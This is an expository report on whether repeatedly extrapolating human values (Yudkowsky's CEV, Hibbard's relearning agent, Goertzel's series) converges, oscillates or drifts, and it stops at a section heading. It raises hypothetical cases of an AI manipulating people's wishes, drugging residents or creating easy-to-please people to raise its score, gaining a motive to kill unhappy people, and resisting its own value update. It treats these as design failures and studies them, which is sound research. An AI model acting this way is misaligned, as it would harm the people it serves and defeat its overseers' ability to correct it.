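# Re-running the extrapolation of human values: does it converge, oscillate or drift?

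## What it means to extrapolate people's values more than once

Some designs for very powerful AI would have it act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, even where that differs from what they ask for today. The best known is CEV, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). An AI would estimate what every living person would want under those conditions, then act where their wishes agree. Agreement depends on the strength of the wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

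An AI that acts on an estimate of people's extrapolated values changes the world, and this changes what people believe and value. Suppose the AI makes the estimate again twenty years later. Its first estimate will have helped to shape the people it now studies. The second estimate may match the first. If it differs, the AI acts on the difference, and people will have changed again by the third estimate. Whether the estimates converge, oscillate or drift depends on how people respond to what the AI does and on what exactly it computes about them.

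### Volition and the extrapolator

Fred has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's *decision* is box A and his *volition* is box B, because he would pick box B if he knew where the diamond was. A helper who knew this and gave him box A anyway would be following his request without helping him. Volition means what a person would want under better conditions.

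Extrapolation is easiest when a person only lacks facts. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal on the explanatory website Arbital, lists three ways to improve on someone's present judgement: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge, perhaps with some extra self-control. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who sincerely believes they are campaigning to outlaw green shoes out of public spirit might stop on seeing how much of their motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

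Yudkowsky then gives a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code Fred would want a safe AI to have. We would have to imagine Fred going through years of schooling before he could answer, and the different Freds who might come out of it would probably write different programs.

Yudkowsky calls the procedure that extrapolates people's values a "dynamic"; this report calls it an *extrapolator*. It takes in a model of people as they are, which might be a complete readout of a brain or only an approximate model of a mind, along with other things the AI knows, such as which box holds the diamond. It returns an estimate of their volition. To do this, it tries to approximate the opinions a person would hold after gaining new knowledge, sitting and thinking for a year, or growing up for another fifty years. The AI would predict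 these opinions without doing any of this to anyone. For a whole population, it would also have to predict how people would influence one another along the way, and it would return a range of possibilities with probabilities attached. A procedure can fit this description and still give worthless results, as in Yudkowsky's example of one that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

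Three of Yudkowsky's terms describe how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated volition is. For example, the best possible prediction may be that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is how much the volition contradicts itself, as when you would not want a banana if you were given one but would complain if you weren't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to your present self, ranging from wishes you would accept at once to wishes you would find incomprehensible.

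### The loop

One use of the extrapolator, on one population at one time, is a *run*. A later run, on the population as it has since become, is a *re-extrapolation*. An AI that keeps re-extrapolating goes round a loop:

1. It reads the population, building a model of the people then alive.
2. It computes that population's volition.
3. It acts on the result.
4. It reads the changed population, and carries on from step 2.

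A little notation makes this easier to discuss. Let P(n) stand for the population at run n, meaning both who is alive and what they believe and value. Let E stand for the extrapolator and V(n) for the answer it returns. Then

V(n) = E(P(n))

P(n+1) = R(P(n), V(n))

The function R, for response, covers everything that happens to people between one run and the next. Part of that is *influence*, any effect of the AI's actions on the values, beliefs or membership of the population it reads. The rest would have happened anyway, as people age, argue, have children and die. The AI reads only P(n+1), where both kinds of change are mixed together.

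Many methods for aligning AI with human preferences in effect have no R. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) criticises existing approaches for assuming that preferences are fixed, when people's preferences change and the AI itself may change them.

In the equations, each answer affects the next only through its effect on people, so two populations could give the same answer today and, after identical treatment, different answers next time. The equations also hold the extrapolator, E, fixed. Yudkowsky expected humanity's volition to rewrite the programmers' first extrapolator, perhaps beyond recognition. If that happened between two runs, the answer could change even if nobody had changed their mind.

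### Repetition inside a run and between runs

Discussions of CEV use words like "iterate" and "converge" for processes that have little in common. The most important difference is whether real people change while the process runs.

Suppose the extrapolator needs to determine, within a single run, what counts as wiser. It cannot define wisdom as whatever you would mean by it if you were wiser, because that definition is circular. Yudkowsky proposes working in steps instead. The extrapolator first works out what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then what definition that somewhat wiser self would choose, and so on until the evaluation can "iterate into a steady state". These selves are all imaginary, and every step takes place within one calculation of E(P(n)).

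Repeated extrapolation can go wrong even without outside influence. AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) reported experiments with a probabilistic reasoning program that started with an inconsistent set of beliefs and repaired it by replacing one belief at a time with another that fitted better with the rest. Sometimes the program ended up with a set very different from the original, even when there was a consistent set close to it. Goertzel noted that this process is not quite the same as CEV, but the results are a reason to examine the intermediate steps as well as the final result.

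A single run must also account for its own effects. CEV tries to predict what people will later regret, but its output would be one of the main influences on that future. Yudkowsky recognised this problem in 2004 but had not yet found an order of evaluation that avoided infinite recursion. Arbital raises a related objection to simply asking an AI what civilisations will think in a thousand years, which is that the AI affects what they will think. In both cases the feedback is part of a forecast, whereas when the extrapolation is re-run, earlier outputs have already affected living people.

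In the basic case, the extrapolation is run again on people who have changed since the first run. An AI might, for example, act on its first answer by ending the need to work for a living. Thirty years later, much of the population would never have held a job, and what the old population believed about effort, status or leisure would survive mainly in the memories of the elderly. The next run would start from these people's values, which the first answer would have shaped even if they had never heard of the extrapolator.

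Extrapolating again is further complicated if people have read the previous answer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount how the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished in the 1950s between private predictions, which don't affect events, and public ones, which can change what they predict. A public prediction can become more accurate, as when a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, making the visitor more likely to watch. It can also become less accurate, as when a traffic service forecasts an empty road and drivers fill it. Publishing a volition could have either effect. Some people would adopt the wish because a powerful AI had told them it was theirs. Others would resist; Goertzel expected most people to be extremely wary of a machine that imposed a volition on them and told them it was what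 they really wanted. The next run would then reflect these reactions too.

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid this altogether. He thought people should work out their own philosophies, and that an AI would do harm by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning. If they came to rely on consulting their volitions, they might one day be told, "The only answering procedure you know is asking your volition." Keeping the answer secret would spare people the effect of reading it, except to the extent that they could guess it from what the AI did, but they would still have to live in the world the AI had shaped according to that answer.

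### A town that rebuilds its streets every year

The remaining terms come from the study of feedback, and a town planning office can illustrate them. Every January the planners ask residents how they would like to get around. They correct the replies for plain mistakes, such as thinking the bus takes twice as long as it does, and then rebuild the streets to match. The survey and corrections together form a very simple extrapolator. Its output is a single number, the share of road space for buses and bicycles.

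Rebuilding the streets can change what residents want from them. In *Linking residential mobility with daily mobility*, a panel study of people in the Netherlands before and after they moved home, Tao (2024) argues that attitudes to travel vary over time and that the neighbourhood reshapes them. Attitudes also affect where people live, since keen drivers may look for a street with parking. So the town's survey results can change because residents have changed their minds or because different residents have moved in. Both count as influence if the planners' rebuilding caused them.

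A *fixed point* is an answer that, once acted on, leads the next run to return the same answer. For example, the planners give 40% of the road to buses and bicycles, residents live with it for a year, and the next survey comes out at 40% again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner introduce the idea with a public forecast that still comes true after publication. A fixed point need not be a good plan, and one repeated answer doesn't prove that the town has settled. The survey might give 40% two years running while commuters leave and students arrive, then jump once there are enough students.

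An *attractor* is a fixed point, or a repeating cycle, that runs from nearby starting points move towards. If towns that start at 35% or 45% both edge closer to 40% each year, then 40% is an attractor. Towns move away from some other fixed points. For example, driving and taking the bus might be equally convenient at exactly 50%, but any tilt might make the more popular option quicker, and so even more popular in the next survey. A town could stay at 50% only if it started there and nothing ever disturbed it. Such a town may have one attractor where nearly everyone drives and another where hardly anyone does, so where it ends up depends on its early choices. Yudkowsky allowed for something similar in CEV, where different acceptable first definitions of volition might "fall into different self-consistent attractors".

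*Gain* is how much the next run's answer changes for each unit of change in this run's answer. Suppose the planners give buses and bicycles ten percentage points more than they otherwise would have, and as a result respondents to next year's survey ask for four points more. The gain is 0.4. Gain can also be negative. If the extra bus lanes cause traffic jams that lead respondents to ask for six points less, the gain is −0.6. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a related quantity, sensitivity, in their account of predictive models retrained on populations that the models have altered. The size of the sensitivity helps determine whether the retraining settles.

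*Oscillation* means that the answers swing back and forth from run to run. For example, residents might ask for car lanes because bus lanes cause jams, then ask for bus lanes again because the car lanes have slowed the buses. The swings may shrink, persist or grow. Confusion can produce the same pattern. Suppose someone wants a banana only when there isn't one, and an AI runs its extrapolator on them every morning. It would give them a banana on Monday, take it away on Tuesday and bring it back on Wednesday.

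*Drift* means answers that keep moving without returning. A steady push can cause it, as when each rebuild makes driving slightly worse, a few more drivers leave, and respondents to the next survey ask for slightly more of the same. Accumulated chance can also cause it, if each year's survey result depends partly on who happened to reply and the rebuilding then makes that accident permanent. Stuart Armstrong observes in *Values determined by "stopping" properties* that removing one kind of push, an AI's power to manipulate the extrapolation of human values, still leaves a random walk. The town cannot drift forever in one direction because road space runs out at 100%, but values have no such obvious limit.

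### Three views and four questions

Yudkowsky's plan is to extrapolate values once, from the people alive at the start, and let the result determine what, if anything, comes after it. Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), would instead have the AI relearn people's values periodically, and Goertzel likewise wanted a summary of humanity that evolves as humanity does. Armstrong distrusts any answer justified mainly by the fact that it has stopped changing. They differ on four questions: when repeated extrapolation settles on a stable answer, whose values should be used to judge a change that the AI caused, how strongly AI systems influence people in practice, and whether repeated runs correct errors or compound them.

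## The case for running the extrapolation once

Yudkowsky did not expect the programmers of a powerful AI to get human values right, so he wanted them to build something that would not leave humanity stuck with their mistakes. In 2004 he settled on the *initial dynamic*, an extrapolator whose main job would be to work out what people would want to replace it with.

### An extrapolator meant to be replaced

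Programmers who write ten moral rules into an AI have to get all ten right, and Yudkowsky guessed that if he listed ten rights himself, at least three would be wrong. An extrapolator can have faults, as long as it works well enough to answer the question "What dynamic for extrapolating a volition would we want?" It then uses its answer to rewrite or replace itself, a step Yudkowsky calls *renormalization*. The replacement might be a better extrapolator, but people might turn out to want a legislature, a constitution, or no AI at all.

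The first version must still be precise enough to run as a program and good enough to answer extremely complicated questions about what people want. Yudkowsky compares it to an AI that is just capable enough to start improving its own code. The programmers could spend years adjusting that AI before it rewrote itself completely.

An AI that re-extrapolates applies the same extrapolator, E, to a population that has changed. In renormalization, E instead takes the starting population, P(1), as input and returns a new extrapolator, E′, which the AI can then apply to the same people. Yudkowsky gives no timetable for rewriting E, though he writes of humankind's will shaping the system "in its first moments".

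While finishing the essay, he decided that he had confused a device for asking what people want with a good world for them to live in afterwards. He had drafted rules for that world, including one that the AI should set a few background rules anyone could learn and leave the details of people's lives alone. He now thought such rules should stay out of the first extrapolator because they were complicated, they were guesses, and they would be hard to remove. For example, if the AI can change its rules only by compromise between everyone's wishes, people who want to abolish that requirement have to compromise over abolishing it.

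The same worry explains why the first extrapolator pools everyone's wishes instead of granting each person their own. A collective system can become an individual one if the pooled wishes favor that, but a system of separate wishes has no way to redesign how those wishes interact, so any mistake the programmers made about that would be permanent.

Yudkowsky does not discuss a timetable for re-extrapolating, but one would fail the same test. "Extrapolate again every twenty years" is another guess, and a good first extrapolator could work out whether people would want it. Arbital argues similarly for extrapolating only living humans at the start, since their extrapolated wishes can add animals or the dead if including them would be right. The argument is weaker for re-runs, because an error in the first run could also distort its judgement about whether a second is necessary.

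### Why not ask the people who come later?

An AI that serves whatever people come to want has a reason to change what they want. Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) illustrates this with an AI that earns points for satisfying its programmer. The programmer weakly wants something scarce, and supplying 20 units of it would earn the AI 20 points. If the programmer strongly wanted something plentiful, such as iron atoms, supplying 30 units would earn the AI 60 points. So the AI alters the programmer to crave iron atoms and makes many of them. Forbidding the AI to modify the programmer would also forbid conversation, since talking to people changes them. If only particular methods were forbidden, the AI would look for others.

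He compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first works out what 2 + 3 is. The second works out what it will display when someone presses those keys, so any number it displays is correct. An AI that rewrites people's wishes and then counts them as satisfied resembles the second calculator. A commenter on the essay suggested defining human values by things that happened before the AI was switched on, because the AI could not alter those. A single reading of the starting population defines them in this way.

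Yudkowsky's *Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing* (2004), a mailing-list message, pursues the same end by a different method. The AI would treat its own decision-making as an approximation of what extrapolated humankind would decide, rather than treating human wishes as an outside target to satisfy. Extrapolated humankind would presumably decide against being altered to want iron atoms.

This argument applies most strongly to an AI that scores itself on people's future wishes. An AI that acted only on its latest estimate, and gained nothing from making the next one easier to satisfy, would have no motive to manipulate anyone, though it could still change people by accident.

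Another reason to start from present people is that later generations may go wrong even without manipulation. Arbital describes a scenario in which an AI does nothing for a thousand years, while everyone tries to modify their own brains and accidentally ends up in permanent bliss. Asking those people what they value would not reveal what their ancestors would have concluded after careful thought. Extrapolation is supposed to exclude such accidents.

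### How a single run can repeat itself

Running the extrapolation once still involves a lot of repetition, all of it on imaginary versions of the people the AI has read. In Yudkowsky's plan, the extrapolator first works out which of Fred's desires Fred would want it to count, and then what kind of AI his volition favors. If Fred hates Steve but wishes he were free of hatred, the extrapolator might leave out the wish to kill Steve and then extrapolate the rest.

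Each step can use only what earlier steps have defined, so the extrapolator approaches wisdom through a series of slightly wiser selves. The first self only knows more and thinks faster, and neither condition requires a definition of wisdom. In his replies to comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky explains that without this ordering, if a person's volition is defined as whatever that same volition specifies, the calculation either never finishes or can return anything.

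The AI also tracks the growing distance between each new self and the original person. In the 2004 plan, the wishes of distant selves count for much less as reasons to do something than as reasons not to do it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Yudkowsky thought at the time that this was one of the rules that might not belong in the first extrapolator.

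### When the answer changes the future it depends on

Unlike the steps towards a wiser self, which start from the person as they are today, the search for future regrets has no starting point. To choose an action, the AI must predict what people will regret, but it can't predict that without already knowing which action it will choose. Yudkowsky had not yet resolved this infinite recursion in 2004.

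Suppose the AI is deciding whether to let people edit their own emotions. If it allows editing, people a century later may have edited themselves and be glad they did. If it forbids editing, they may be equally glad that nobody tampered with them. Both choices pass the test of predicted regret, so the AI would need some other reason to pick one. In another case, people would regret whichever choice the AI made. Some predictions that affect their own outcomes do have a consistent answer, but there are two in the first case and none in the second.

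Arbital avoids part of the difficulty by defining CEV as what idealised versions of the people who exist now would want. These imaginary people do not have to live in the future that the AI creates, so its actions do not shape their values. But to judge an action, they would need to know how it would affect real people, including how it would change what those people want. Arbital still lists recursion among the reasons why CEV is too hard for a first attempt at advanced AI.

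### More than one stable answer

Two teams might start with different but reasonable definitions of volition. Their extrapolators could rewrite themselves until neither would make any further changes, and still produce different results. Each would be the best possible extrapolator by its own standard. Yudkowsky suggested that a CEV could survey the possible starting points and endpoints, and predict whether wiser and kinder philosophers would find one of them clearly best. If they would not, he was prepared to accept any that gave people a good place to live.

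He accepted this partly because he thought some arbitrary influence was unavoidable. The programmers' choices would affect the far future, but so might a bird singing outside their window. He had started thinking about volition after reading Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora*. Programmers could not eliminate their influence but could refrain from using it to get their own way.

By 2008 Yudkowsky was applying a similar idea to individuals. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he wrote that people are not very consistent to begin with, so hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead them to different conclusions. His main proposal was to have the AI consider every order and see where the results agreed. Where they did not, he said the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open", meaning keep several good enough futures available and let people choose. This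 helps when one extrapolator can see all the possible conclusions, but less so when the disagreement comes from the programmers' original definition of volition, because the AI may never consider definitions they did not think of.

Goertzel (2005) was less willing to accept several endpoints. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, he supposed that highly intelligent minds tended to reach one of only a few conclusions, and that the same person could reach different ones in different surroundings. He was not at all comfortable with choosing whichever conclusion most people would reach most often. Dividing the universe between the conclusions in proportion to their popularity might satisfy nobody, since the people who reached each one might object to the division.

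Goertzel proposed letting humanity study the result of the first extrapolation, extrapolating again from the people who had studied it, and continuing until several results in a row roughly agreed. He granted that if the first extrapolator were correct, the later ones should simply agree with it, but he wanted to repeat the process because a real extrapolator would rely on many approximations. Those approximations are a serious problem for a single run, because a faulty extrapolator has to use its own faulty reasoning to repair itself. Repeating the process also has a drawback, since people who have studied the first answer may agree with it because it persuaded them.

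### What takes the place of later runs

In Yudkowsky's plan, the AI can leave some questions open at the start, because some of humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not yet made. If the AI predicts that people might equally well choose to stay on Earth or to leave it, the volition has high *spread* on that question, and the AI should keep both options open until they decide. Yudkowsky also accepts that the first answer may become outdated. In the same passage he writes that "our coherent extrapolated volition may change" as people grow up and make more decisions.

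He also expected voting to gradually replace extrapolation. A person's present decision always counts for something in their volition, but the AI may overrule it if their future self would be horrified by the result. As people become wiser and better informed, they make fewer such decisions, until their decisions match their volitions closely enough that a direct vote gives the same answer as the extrapolator. The programmers would not need to set a date for the change, because the extrapolator would already give increasing weight to what people actually chose.

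Yudkowsky relied on what he called an escape hatch to deal with mistakes. The AI would search for consequences that people would later find appalling and change course before they happened: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." If people's extrapolated volitions opposed having an AI act on extrapolated volitions at all, the system would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down. Before the final launch, the programmers could also switch the AI off, for example if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, but they could not adjust the result to suit themselves. They might appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

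Yudkowsky was wary of giving even the judge too much power. An American from 1800 who saw the country in 2000 might have been horrified by much of it, including interracial marriage. People today would probably find something equally shocking in a good future. A present-day judge who could reject whatever seemed repugnant might therefore reject moral progress.

Most of these substitutes require the AI to keep observing people after it starts acting. To leave a decision to them, it must find out what they decide, and to give their choices more weight as they grow wiser, it must check whether they have. By then the AI will have influenced the people it is observing. Under this plan, running the extrapolation once means that the first run determines how later choices count. The 2004 essay can be read in other ways. In the comments on *Morality as Fixed Computation*, one reader asked whether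 the AI should fix its values from the people alive at the start or keep recalibrating them as humanity changed, and could not tell from the essay which Yudkowsky intended.

### Arbital's changes to the plan

Arbital keeps the reading of existing humans and mentions that the AI may later rewrite itself, but it says much less about what would follow and doesn't describe a switch to direct voting. It also moves CEV later. In its proposal, the first advanced AI should carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and people could agree in advance to attempt CEV with a second one.

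Arbital also describes a more elaborate check, in case most people's extrapolated wishes would permit them to create artificial people and enslave them. The AI would first compute everyone's CEV, then a separate CEV for the project's contributors, which could only approve or reject the first. If the contributors' CEV rejected it, the AI would recompute everyone's CEV, leaving out any part of their extrapolated decision-making that would disregard other people if it had unchecked power. A second rejection would shut the AI down. Although this could mean three computations, all of them would use people as they were at the start, so none would be a re-extrapolation.

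### Hibbard's objection

Yudkowsky's essay was first titled *Collective Volition*, as he announced in *Update to Friendly AI theory* (2004), and early critics called the proposal CV. One of these critics, Hibbard, objected in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) to its idea of a "final" state of the human future. He thought all of history suggested an endless process in which further progress was always possible. He accepted that history might settle down one day, but thought a plan for safe AI should not depend on it. He preferred a continuing interaction between a superintelligence and humanity to a volition worked out in advance and then used as the AI's values. He also doubted that the calculation would produce a single volition, because any prediction covers a range of possible futures and people might want different things in each.

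Yudkowsky's essay contains a good reply to much of this. He uses "final dynamics" to mean the extrapolators that a series of rewrites might end in. He did not think people would use CEV for ever, and when a reader asked why humanity could not improve itself instead, he said that CEV would provide "a breathing space to grow up". He compared its help to emergency first aid, after which people would decide their own future. He had also allowed for the failure that Hibbard predicted, since humanity's extrapolated wishes might include nothing that humanity coherently wants.

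But a temporary system can make permanent decisions. Yudkowsky guessed that whatever replaced the first extrapolator would include a bill of rights, and that this bill might bind every later system "forever, even if we change our minds later". He left that decision to humanity's extrapolated volition because he did not think he was wise enough to make it himself. If the first run chose permanent rights, people born centuries later would live under them whether or not they agreed. The plan therefore lets one generation's extrapolated wishes determine which questions later generations may reopen, even though it does not require history to reach a final state.

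## The case for re-running it as people change

In his 2005 critique, Hibbard said little beyond wanting a superintelligence to keep interacting with humanity. By 2014 he had a mathematical design for an AI that keeps relearning people's values indefinitely. Goertzel also proposes repeated extrapolation, but people see each answer and the process ends when the answers agree.

### An agent that only learns

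An AI must be powerful to learn human values accurately, but a powerful AI that does not yet know those values is dangerous. Hibbard calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, and he doubts that people can solve it by writing their values down. In experiments he cites, men chose which of two photographs of women's faces they preferred, and the researchers sometimes handed them the other one. Many of the men happily explained why they had chosen the face they had turned down. Hibbard would rather have the AI learn values from examples. Translation programs had improved this way, by learning from large samples of real language instead of following linguists' rules.

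He divides the work between two agents. A learning agent builds a model of the world and the people in it, but takes no action. It needs to see how people respond to an AI, so many separate helper programs act in its place. Each helper talks to one person and never to another helper, so none of them learns enough about society to manipulate it. After a period the designers choose, the learning agent reports its model.

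Hibbard proves that the learning agent has nothing to gain from a false report. The agent looks for the model that best explains its recorded history, and that history is complete before it reports, so the report cannot improve the model's fit. The proof covers the report's honesty but not its accuracy, which depends on how long the designers let the agent watch and how much computing power they give it.

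### Modelled people rate the possible futures

To choose an action, the acting agent then predicts the future each option would lead to and asks the modelled people to rate it from 0 to 1. The models of parents or guardians answer for small children. Real people could never rate so many futures, and someone writing down their values would not think of most of them. Voters in a democracy have to guess what a policy will do, but here the AI predicts the results and the modelled people only judge them.

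Hibbard's procedure is what this report calls a modest extrapolator. It corrects for people's ignorance of consequences but does not estimate what they would think after years of reflection. Its answers therefore stay close to people's present values and change when those values do.

The agent must also combine the ratings. The scale from 0 to 1 works like one person, one vote, because nobody can add more than 1 to the total. But a simple average might let the AI neglect a miserable few in exchange for small gains to everyone else. The political philosopher John Rawls wanted social and economic inequalities to benefit the worst-off most. An AI could take this to the limit by maximising the lowest rating, but then a single person whom nothing could satisfy would leave it unable to improve its score. Hibbard's compromise is to pass each rating r through a function f before averaging over the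 N people:

score = (f(r₁) + f(r₂) + … + f(r_N)) / N

The function f is increasing and concave, so it rises more slowly at higher ratings. One example is f(r) = r(3 − r)/2. With this function, raising one person's rating from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.125 to the sum, while raising someone else's from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065. Hibbard compares the effect to progressive taxation.

### Why present people judge future worlds

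An AI that seeks high ratings could get them by changing the people who give them. In 2001 Hibbard himself proposed an AI with this flaw, which would learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and treat it as a reward. He later accepted that such an AI might alter people to make them express more happiness.

His remedy concerns the *utility function*, the rule by which the AI scores possible outcomes. It has three arguments, or inputs:

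u(h_m, h_x, h′)

- h_m is the history from which the AI has learned its model.
- h_x is the history up to the moment at which the modelled people give their ratings.
- h′ is the history that includes the future they are rating.

Hibbard sets h_x, which determines who rates each future, equal to h_m. The AI therefore maximises u(h_m, h_m, h′), in which people as they are now rate every future. If h_x were the same as h′, future people would rate their own world, and the AI could raise its score by altering them.

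Suppose the AI could either improve a city or drug its residents so that they loved it as it was. The drugged residents might rate their city at 1, but present residents, considering that future in advance, might rate it at 0.1. The AI goes by the present residents' rating. It gains nothing by making people easier to please, because doing so later can't change its existing model of them.

Present people have never lived in the futures they must rate, so the AI connects two copies of its model. A simulated present-day person in one copy explores the sights and sounds of a simulated future in the other, then rates it with a number. Hibbard concedes that looking at a future is a less accurate way to judge it than experiencing it, but expects that people as a whole would recognise a catastrophe. Slow changes may be harder to judge. Someone visiting briefly might not notice that the inhabitants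 had lost all interest in privacy, or might notice but not understand why.

Letting present people judge is one of many choices. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight formal objectives for people whose values change.

### Why the ratings have to be updated

People change, so ratings taken from "people as they are now" soon go out of date. Hibbard therefore wants the acting agent to keep learning, perhaps at every time step. The agent would add its new observations to h_m, learn a new model, and take its ratings from people as they are by then.

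He accepts that letting an AI's values change is risky, but he thinks it would be worse if they diverged badly from humanity's. People will want to become richer, more intelligent and better educated, and their values will change as they do. They would then see it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world to serve their old values, much as people today would hate to live under the prejudices of past centuries.

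This is a strong argument against freezing people's present values, but a weaker one against freezing their extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky shared the worry and wanted the extrapolator to look far enough ahead to find what later generations would condemn. He suggested that practices such as sending children to school and keeping chimpanzees in cages might one day seem as bad as slavery. If a single run could predict such discoveries, the AI could act on them at once. Hibbard's AI models people who do not grow wiser, so it would keep helping to cage chimpanzees until living people changed their minds.

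Values can also change for the worse. Hibbard points out that the Nazis came to power in a democracy, and he admits that trusting the collective judgement of all humans is risky. His AI would adopt the worse values at its next update. It might even have helped cause the change by accident, and it would then be relying on the judgement of people it had altered.

Hibbard doubts that the updates would ever settle on a final utility function, partly because people would keep changing. The AI's model should improve as its record grows, but he considers convergence on a perfect model purely theoretical because the universe has so many possible states.

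### Newcomers and the dead

An AI could also raise its score by creating people who are easy to please. Hibbard prevents this by taking ratings only from people alive at the end of h_m, so anyone the AI creates later has no say in whether it should create them.

The list of people still has to change from one update to the next. Hibbard suggests that those already on it should decide by consensus who counts as human at the next step. They could admit beings created in new ways whose values deserve to be represented. Yudkowsky likewise let the majority's extrapolated volition decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. In Hibbard's version each list chooses its successor, so the effects of the AI's influence on people could accumulate. If life with the AI made one generation less willing to admit newcomers, those it excluded would have no say in the next decision about membership.

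People also die, and removing the dead from the list would be dangerous. Suppose three people rate their prospects at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, for an average of 0.7. If the third person died and were removed, the average would rise to 0.9, so an AI that foresaw this would have a reason to kill unhappy people. Hibbard keeps the dead on the list with a rating of zero, so the average falls to 0.6 instead. That zero stays the same whatever the AI does next, so it doesn't affect the AI's later choices. Hibbard has another reason here to reject maximising the lowest rating, because a single death would hold that rating at zero permanently.

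He considered a different rule, under which the AI would remove people only after they had died, just before it worked out its next action. That rule would not lead the AI to kill anyone, but it would make the AI's program do something the AI might not choose if it were maximising its score.

### An AI with a reason to prevent its own update

Regular updates create the same kind of conflict on a larger scale. Suppose people today give high ratings to a future with plenty of cheap beef, and the AI predicts that in thirty years most people will find cattle farming abhorrent. After an update, the AI would start closing farms. That would score badly on today's ratings, which it is maximising now, so it has a reason to prevent the update.

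Hibbard admits that such an inconsistency might lead an AI to change its own definition. He also proves that, under certain conditions, an AI that maximizes a utility function will not choose to modify that function. The proof assumes that modifying the function is an action, which the AI would take only if it scored best under the current function. In Hibbard's definition, the AI's program instead updates the function on schedule, however the update scores under the current one.

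### Goertzel's series

Hibbard's AI acts on every set of ratings, and his design does not require it to show them to anyone. Goertzel would show people every answer but would not act on one until several in a row were roughly the same.

Two hypotheses led Goertzel to the idea. The first is that superhumanly intelligent minds fall into one of a few attractors, and the second is that a person's environment can determine which one. He did not know whether either was true, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could not rule them out.

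If both are true, a single extrapolation depends on a hidden choice about the range of environments in which people would grow wiser. A different range could make a different attractor the most common. Goertzel asked whether Yudkowsky's Last Judge should cancel the plan on learning this. He thought the problem too subtle for a judge who could answer only yes or no.

The series makes the choice of environment explicit. It covers only futures in which humanity builds a succession of extrapolators and studies their results. Goertzel acknowledged that these might be a small share of all possible futures. He liked the idea mainly because it gave living people an explicit part in deciding their own fate, instead of leaving the decision to a computation.

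However, studying the first answer could push people towards the attractor it describes. The series of answers might then converge because the first extrapolator's errors had helped determine where people ended up.

Goertzel thought agreement over a few rounds would give only a "somewhat trustable" approximation. He joked that the philosophical problem of induction would remain, since past agreement cannot guarantee future agreement. He also thought accurate extrapolators would be far harder to build than superhuman AI, so the series was unlikely to matter before such AI existed. He sketched another version in which a superhuman AI builds the first extrapolator and AIs join humanity in studying the results, but warned that this AI might lose interest in the task once it was smarter than its makers. He offered these ideas for stimulation and amusement, not as a solution to safe AI.

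### What agreement would show

Suppose the question is how much of the Earth's land to leave wild. Before anyone has read an extrapolation, humanity's volition is 50%, but the first extrapolator mistakenly returns 60%.

In one version of the story, people study the answer, find it unconvincing and keep their views. Later extrapolators make different approximations and return 47%, 51%, 50% and 50%. The agreement at the end is good evidence, because extrapolators with different faults produced the same figure and the earlier answers had not changed people's views.

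In another version, people find 60% persuasive and adopt it. The second and third extrapolators read these people correctly and so return 60%. The series passes Goertzel's test sooner than in the first version, but the answer it settles on is the first machine's mistake. The answers would also agree if people ignored them all but every extrapolator read ten points too high.

People who study a proposal and come to prefer it may have learned something, as a defender of the series could argue. But volition already includes what people would conclude after learning more and thinking for longer. If they would have reached 60% that way, the first extrapolator was right to return it. The case is doubtful if they reached 60% only because a machine had told them it was their own considered wish.

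An experiment could separate these possibilities. One group would study an answer of 40%, another an answer of 60%, and a third no answer. If later extrapolations of all three groups came out near 50%, the result would not depend on what people had read. If the extrapolations of the first two groups stayed near the answers they had studied, people would have absorbed what they were shown. Running the experiment on all of humanity would mean misleading many people and keeping the groups apart. An extrapolator could run it on simulated people without deceiving anyone, but the result would then rely on the machine whose accuracy was in doubt.

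### Whether people should see the answer at all

Yudkowsky would have stopped the series at its first step, because he did not want people to see a CEV's reasoning or come to depend on it. He also worried that people who argued against their own extrapolated volition would be opposing views they would otherwise have come to hold, and might invent reasons to reject a good answer.

Both reactions would spoil Goertzel's test. The next answer will agree with the first if people defer to it, and may disagree if they rebel, whether or not the first was right.

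Yudkowsky wanted a CEV that would "shut up and help", and he did not want anyone to treat it as an authority. He felt no obligation to change his own opinions to match it, because he needed to make his own decisions so that he could one day "grow up and vote". He also guessed that a CEV would look for a plan that was good enough across many possible futures for humanity. Such a plan might not match the best decision of any actual person, so it would be a poor source of moral guidance.

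If an answer is kept secret, the public cannot point out mistakes in it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues for openness about a simpler object, the written list of principles, or "constitution", that some developers use to train AI systems. It says that such a list lets the public understand and debate a model's values, which is much harder when the values come from the opaque choices of crowdworkers. Yudkowsky's objection has less force here, because a constitution is a text that people wrote and is not presented as the reader's own wiser judgement, so it is easier to disagree with. Hibbard took a middle position. He wanted developers to be open about the design and purpose of an advanced AI, and wanted people to consent to being modelled, but his scheme does not depend on publishing the ratings.

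### Revising an AI's written values with the public

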